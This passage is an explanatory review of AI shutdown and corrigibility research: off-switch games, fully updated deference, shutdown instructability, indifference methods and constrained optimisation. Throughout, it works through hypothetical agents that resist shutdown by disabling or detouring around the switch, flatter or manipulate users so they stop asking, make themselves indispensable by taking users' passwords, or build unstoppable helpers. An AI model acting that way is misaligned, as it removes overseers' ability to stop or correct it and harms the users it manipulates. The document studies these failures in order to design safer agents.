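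But a designer has to think of that doubt and build it in. Carey mentions that faulty priors and discount rates can have similar effects, and an agent that doubts only its signs is still exposed to those errors. To be safe in general, the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. Designers would use approximations instead, which would have to be free of serious bugs and let the agent learn the right things in unforeseen circumstances.

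### Fully updated deference

An agent that defers to a human because the human knows something it does not loses that reason once it learns the same thing. This is the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

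The agent might do best by its own estimate if it avoided shutdown, studied people until it had little left to learn, and then acted on what it learned. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. In the +2/−3 example with a human who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 1.17. Disabling the switch and finding out U_a another way is worth 1.4 minus the utility lost by investigating, so the agent prefers to investigate if that loss is less than 0.23. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already raised this possibility, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as a further condition on their result, so that deference depends on the agent's other sources of information as well as on its calibration.

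Designers cannot easily keep the agent deferential by making human values impossible to learn. The agent defers only if the human's requests are evidence about her values, and in that case the rest of her behaviour probably is too. The agent averages over any uncertainty that no evidence could resolve, and then behaves as though it had a fixed goal.

This may not be a separate objection from Carey's. If the agent's prior and its model of human behaviour are right, then by the time it stops deferring it has learned what the human wants. If they are wrong, it may settle confidently on the wrong values and resist correction, like the agent with the sign error. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) makes much the same point, that misspecification causes the trouble once the agent has fully updated. The problem does add a concern about timing, since a misspecified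 agent might defer throughout testing, while it is still unsure, and stop afterwards.

### Loosening the other assumptions

Deference can also fail when the reward model is correct. Freedman and Gleave let the off-switch game run for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, and the human responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut off. The robot infers that the first action is bad, but the second might be valuable over the remaining 99 rounds, so it stays on and proposes that instead. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this, because she can then reject an action without asking for shutdown, and the robot has no reason to resist when she does ask.

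Freedman and Gleave also drop the assumption that asking for feedback has no downside. A robot that asks permission before picking up each mug is safe but nearly useless, so an optimal robot will sometimes act without asking. They find it somewhat reassuring that these failures are mild, since their robots mostly pause or look for more information. The same reassurance does not apply to Carey's faulty agent, which acts without pausing and loses 50.

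In the partially observable game of Garber and colleagues, where the human no longer knows everything that the AI knows, giving her *more* information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant of their file-deletion example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B. The payoffs from running it are:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
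| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

The assistant sees only the type. If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, for an average of 4/3. She can then infer from being asked that the code is type B, so she refuses version 1.0 and approves the others. If the assistant always asked, she could not infer the type, and the average would be 7/6.

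Better communication also has mixed effects. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it always defers in at least one optimal plan. But if it can tell her only part of what it has observed, it can defer less than if it could tell her nothing. Bypassing the human in these games benefits her as measured by the shared payoff, but Garber and colleagues point out that this payoff may not capture everything she cares about.

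*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* models a robot that learns from preferences the human sends it. Even a robot that is uncertain may not defer to an imperfect human, because her errors may outweigh what it would gain by asking. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. If communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty disables the switch even when the human is rational.

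This version still assumes that the human and the robot both know the correct prior. The paper acknowledges that this is unlikely in practice and leaves the effect of other priors to future work, so it does not answer Carey's objection.

Neth questions three premises: that the AI maximises expected utility, that it is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that it has perfect access to the human's preferences. The first two underlie the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. An agent may rationally refuse free information if it gives extra weight to worst cases, because the information could be misleading, or if it thinks its own updating might go wrong. A capable agent probably should allow for such errors, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction.

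The third premise fails in the hotel example, where a small chance of a misleading answer leads Rob to book without asking. That choice may be sensible if Rob's prior is reasonable, but it can look very bad if his prior is strange. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but Neth argues that specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. This argument is close to Carey's. More generally, weakening the assumptions about an AI system makes results apply more widely, but interesting guarantees need strong assumptions that may not hold for real systems.

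### A separate shutdown module

Carey's paper recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify rigorously. The module would watch for shutdown commands and override the agent's other actions. Even if the reward function, the prior or the set of available actions is wrong, the agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have some small incentive to keep it. Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the value-learning framework of CIRL, but did not construct one. The detour games show why the incentive requirement is the hard part, because hard-coded obedience is also a simple module and the faulty agent goes around it.

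Later proposals also separate obedience from the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, meaning that no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying it. A faulty task reward of 54, or even 54 million, would then not change whether the agent obeys. The paper adds that the agent must prefer shutdown only when the human asks for it, and that this dependence is hard to learn from preference data.

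In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi similarly ranks five separate objectives: deference, preserving access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and a bounded task reward. Nayebi proves that the resulting agent is corrigible in the single-round, partially observable off-switch game. The objective of preserving access directly addresses the detour, which hard-coded obedience did not. Designers would still have to specify the safety objectives correctly, and a sign error in one could be worse than a sign error in the task reward. Like Carey's module, this approach rests on the assumption that a few narrow objectives are easier to get right than a complete model of what people value.

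## Shutdown instructability: a definition of safe shutdown and the methods it tests

A shutdown module doesn't help if nobody thinks to use it, or if using it does more damage than leaving the agent on. Carey and Everitt therefore asked what conditions the agent and the human must both meet for shutdown requests to keep the human safe. They called these conditions *shutdown instructability* and used them to test three existing methods and a new one.

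### The shutdown problem

```
D1 ───► H ───► D2 ───► S ───► U
        ▲                     ▲
        └───────── L ─────────┘
```

At D1 the agent can influence the human's request, and at D2 it decides whether to stop. A shutdown problem needs only a directed path through D1, H, D2, S and U in that order, so particular cases can have more nodes and arrows.

This is more general than the off-switch game. The agent can have any set of options at each decision, and the human can behave in any way. The decision to shut down is also separate from the shutdown. If an agent copied itself at D1, choosing to stop at D2 may not bring about S = 0, because the copies must stop too. A human can also bring about S = 0 by pulling the plug, whatever the agent decides.

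Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Suppose continuing the conversation is worth +1 to half its users and −3 to the other half, and stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that does not interfere with its users' judgment and stops when asked is worth 0.5 on average.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent is *obedient* if a request to shut down always results in shutdown:

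P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

A chatbot that opens a new window whenever someone closes the old one is not obedient. It talks to everybody, so its average is −1. The definition of obedience uses the intervention do(H = 0), which forces a shutdown request, to show what a chatbot would do if asked. Without it, a chatbot that had talked all its users out of asking would never have disobeyed anyone. The tests by Biyani and colleagues come close to measuring obedience in this sense, because inserting a shutdown request into a recorded session is an intervention on H.

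The human is *vigilant* if she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, continuing is worse:

E[U | I] < E[U_{S=0} | I] implies H = 0

Here, I is the information that her request depends on, and U_{S=0} is the utility she would get if the agent shut down. She may request shutdown more often than she needs to. Vigilance is a property of the human, but the agent can destroy it. A chatbot that would stop if asked, but steers every conversation so that nobody asks, also averages −1.

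Finally, an agent is *cautious* if shutting it down would not leave the human worse off than the neutral level of 0, on average:

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Without caution, an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the chatbot first makes sure it has the only copy of its users' passwords, so that stopping it is worth −5 to them. Even the users who lose 3 by continuing to use it are now better off not asking it to stop. The users are vigilant and the chatbot is obedient, but the average value to users is −1 again.

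An agent is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. Proposition 6 says that its expected utility for the human is then at least 0. The argument goes case by case through what the human might know when she decides:

1. If continuing would be worse than shutdown, vigilance means that she asks for shutdown, and obedience means that she gets it. Her expected utility is then that of shutdown.
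2. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutdown.
3. Averaging over the cases, E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution makes the right-hand side at least 0.

The guarantee doesn't require the agent to have a correct reward function, or even to maximise anything. This is an advance on the off-switch theorems, which fail in Carey's sign-error example. But the guarantee holds only on average, and it doesn't make the agent useful. An agent that always shuts down immediately meets the definition, provided that shutting down does no harm.

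Shutdown instructability also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let the agent continue because the result is good on balance. Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility would exclude this agent because it rules out any attempt to manipulate the programmers. Carey and Everitt accept the difference partly because behaviour is easier to test than intentions.

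### Shutting down correctly without being under control

Supervising an agent all the time is often impractical, so one might settle for an agent that works out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down with certainty whenever continuing would be worse given the human's information, even if she hasn't asked it to. A shutdown-aligned agent that is also cautious has non-negative expected utility too, and the proof is nearly the same.

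But a chatbot could manipulate its users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they ask. Users who would lose by continuing ask it to continue, so it stops, and the others ask it to stop, so it continues. This chatbot is shutdown aligned and its average value is 0.5, the same as the honest chatbot's, but its users are not in control of it.

The difference shows up if the users come to care only about obedience, which is worth +1 to them when they get it and −1 when they don't. The manipulative chatbot always disobeys, so it now scores −1. Always shutting down would average 0, because half of the users are asking for shutdown.

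Alexander Turner had proposed *non-obstruction* as the underlying reason to want corrigible agents. Roughly, an agent is non-obstructive if having it around is at least as good for the human as shutting it down, and would remain so if her values and behaviour changed in certain ways. Carey and Everitt prove (Theorem 14) that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves the human's vigilance.

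In one direction, the proof reuses the argument above. Changing what the human wants doesn't alter how the agent responds to do(H = 0), so an obedient agent stays obedient, and the human stays vigilant by assumption. For the other direction, suppose that in some situation the agent would disobey or the human would fail to ask for shutdown. Carey and Everitt construct a set of human values under which that one lapse outweighs everything else, which is why their definition requires probability 1. Caution plays no part in the theorem, because an indispensable agent easily produces a better outcome than shutting it down would.

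### Two kinds of indifference

*Utility indifference*, which Carey's detour games had already put under strain, compensates the agent for a shutdown request. If R^N is its normal reward and R^S its shutdown reward, the compensation is

E[R^N | H = 1] − E[R^S | H = 0]

At D1 the agent then simply maximises E[R^N | H = 1], as if no request could arrive.

An agent that plans as if no shutdown request could arrive won't prepare for one. It may let a shutdown mechanism decay, or build helpers that can't be stopped. Carey and Everitt prove that, under four assumptions, utility indifference gives a weak form of shutdown instructability that covers only requests that actually occur. The assumptions are that whatever the agent did at D1, it can still obey; that shutdown is harmless; that both requests are always possible; and that an indifferent agent happens to leave the human vigilant.

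*Causal indifference*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, instead maximises

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)]

The agent plans for both requests but treats their probabilities as outside its influence, which cuts the link from D1 to H. If R^S heavily penalises failing to shut down, building unstoppable helpers is now a bad plan. Causal indifference can therefore give full shutdown instructability, but this still depends on the agent being cautious and leaving the human vigilant.

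Carey and Everitt give an example in which that assumption fails for both methods. In terms of the chatbot, half of the users want to continue, which is worth 1.5 to them, and continuing is worth −4 to the rest. Manipulation, perhaps just flattery, stops half of the second group from asking to leave. The chatbot earns 1 for running, plus a bonus γ if it has used flattery.

Under both methods, the chatbot chooses flattery because 1 + γ is more than 1. It then obeys every shutdown request it gets, but its value to the users is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, compared with 0.75 for an honest chatbot. It has no incentive to control the request here, because it flatters users for the bonus and their silence is a side effect.

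The value of 1.5 corrects the formulas in Carey's thesis, which make running worth −1 even to people who want it. Those formulas would give −1.5 with manipulation and −0.5 without, whereas using 1.5 reproduces the published total of −1/4. The formula for H also swaps "and" and "or" compared with the accompanying text. Neither error affects which policy the two methods choose.

Causal indifference is a special case of the approach proposed in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). This approach rewards an agent only for effects that don't pass through a *delicate* part of the world, one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent evaluates each action as if the delicate part were in the state it would have been in under a default action.

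The earlier machine earns 10 for running and faces a shutdown request with probability 0.5, or 0.1 if it manipulates the human. With "do nothing" as the default and the request as the delicate part, manipulating and not manipulating both score 5, so a tiny penalty for manipulating is enough to deter it, and a tiny bonus is enough to make it manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. The flattered users' vigilance was not stable in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but acknowledge that proving stability is an open challenge.

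With path-specific objectives, designers don't have to say which requests or opinions would be good, but they need a causal model accurate enough to estimate what would have happened under the default.

### CIRL with the wrong model of the human

CIRL does not need to cut the link from D1 to H, because the agent maximises the human's utility U. Carey and Everitt see CIRL as an attempt to achieve shutdown alignment. They prove that it succeeds if the agent has learned L, can control shutdown, knows what the human knows, and serves a human who never asks for shutdown unnecessarily.

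In their counterexample, L is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, meaning that the human wants shutdown, task 1 or task 2. The agent chooses among the same three. Doing the right task is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and shutdown 0. If the agent manipulates the human, any task it does is worth an extra 1, but her request changes. It moves up by one place (from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0) in one model of her and by two places in the other.

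An agent that doesn't manipulate her and does as she asks gets 2/3 under either model. An agent that is sure it knows how manipulation scrambles her requests can do better by manipulating her and decoding them. If its model is wrong, it decodes every request incorrectly.

Carey and Everitt report a utility of −2/3 for this mistake, but their formulas give 0. The size of the bonus for manipulation is what matters:

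| Bonus for manipulation | Honest and obedient | Manipulates, right model | Manipulates, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (their formulas) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −2/3 |

With the paper's bonus of 1, the mistaken agent is useless but not harmful. The published figure of −2/3 corresponds to a bonus of 0, at which the agent gains nothing by manipulating the human. The example works with a bonus of 0.5, because manipulation is then optimal for an agent that is more than 75% sure of its model, and it harms the human if that model is wrong.

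So the counterexample works once repaired, and it extends Carey's objection. In the earlier games the error was in the reward function, whereas this agent has the correct reward function and misunderstands only how the human reacts to manipulation.

### Making the definition a constraint

None of these methods is reliably shutdown instructable, so Carey and Everitt propose imposing the definition directly. Their *constrained optimisation* maximises the expected value of any task reward R, but only over policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If such a policy exists, the method returns one, more or less by definition.

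This deals with a sign error in the task reward. An agent with the faulty reward would still prefer the detour round the button, but the detour violates the obedience constraint because a request would no longer lead to shutdown.

Vigilance and caution are hard to check because they are defined by the human's true utility U. To check whether she asks for shutdown whenever she should, the agent has to know when she should. A designer who could write down U could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button. A sign error in U would also corrupt the vigilance and caution constraints.

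Carey and Everitt raise this problem themselves and reply that designers can approximate vigilance and caution without knowing U, and that the definition specifies what the approximations have to achieve. For vigilance, they suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, training the agent to spell out its consequences, and using interpretability tools to detect lies. For caution, they suggest penalties for large or irreversible effects, such as *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Obedience doesn't depend on U, but it requires the agent to understand what shutting down means, which is not obvious for a system that runs an electricity network or has delegated its work to other agents.

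I find this reply reasonable as a research programme, but it gives up part of the guarantee. If the human misses a harmful case 1% of the time, and each miss leaves her 50 worse off than shutdown would, the lower bound on her expected utility falls by 0.5. That may be tolerable if someone can bound the harm, but Theorem 14 gives no such bound, since it covers values on which a single miss is arbitrarily bad. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases.

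Later work has improved some of the approximations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation by replacing its fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during use. This gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur, which is a more realistic target than preventing them entirely.

### Proposals that avoid the human's utility function

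Nayebi objects to Carey and Everitt's framework because it assumes access to an explicit human utility baseline. Nayebi's alternative is the five ranked objectives described earlier, with deference at the top. The agent scores +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. The weights ensure that the loss from not waiting exceeds any combined gain in truthfulness, low impact and task reward. This requires a bounded task reward. The agent therefore waits even for a human who makes mistakes or knows less than it does. *The Oversight Game* (2025) contrasts this with the off-switch game, since Nayebi's agent doesn't have to be uncertain about anyone's preferences.

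Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an agent can defer perfectly while the human repeatedly approves harmful actions. To prove that the five objectives benefit the human, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution and applies Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6. The argument therefore depends on the human's utility, although the agent's code no longer includes it. This is still progress, because designers can train and test an overseer without first writing down what she values, though somebody has to make sure she notices when things go wrong.

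*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) likewise secures obedience but relies on the designers' initial goal for vigilance and caution. The method lets the agent refuse shutdown without penalty. It then rewards each action as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose a robot values going straight to its target at 10 if it refuses shutdown requests and at 5 if it accepts them, and values a detour to disable the requests at 9. After the transformation, going straight is worth 10 and the detour 9, whether or not the robot accepts requests. Once the bonus is added, the best choice is to go straight and accept requests. In Hudson's gridworld experiments, standard training produced agents that resisted shutdown, while training on the transformed goals did not. But if the original goal rewards flattery, the transformed goal does too, so the chatbot's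 users would be no better protected than under indifference.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a narrower requirement is enough for arguments about existential risk. Agents would need to obey shutdown requests, and not prevent them, only when continuing would lead to existential catastrophe. Thorstad also sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown in those circumstances. Shutdown instructability allows this too, since a vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary.

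Thorstad worries that broader solutions sacrifice too much performance. For example, an agent trained to be neutral about how long it runs keeps choosing at random between a short run and a long one, however much more it could achieve in the long one. The same worry applies to constrained optimisation, which might have to reject nearly every useful policy to ensure vigilance with probability 1. But if an agent has to obey only in catastrophic cases, something has to recognise those cases, and an agent with Carey's sign error would mistake a catastrophe for a success. Requiring obedience to every request avoids relying on the agent's judgment about which requests matter.
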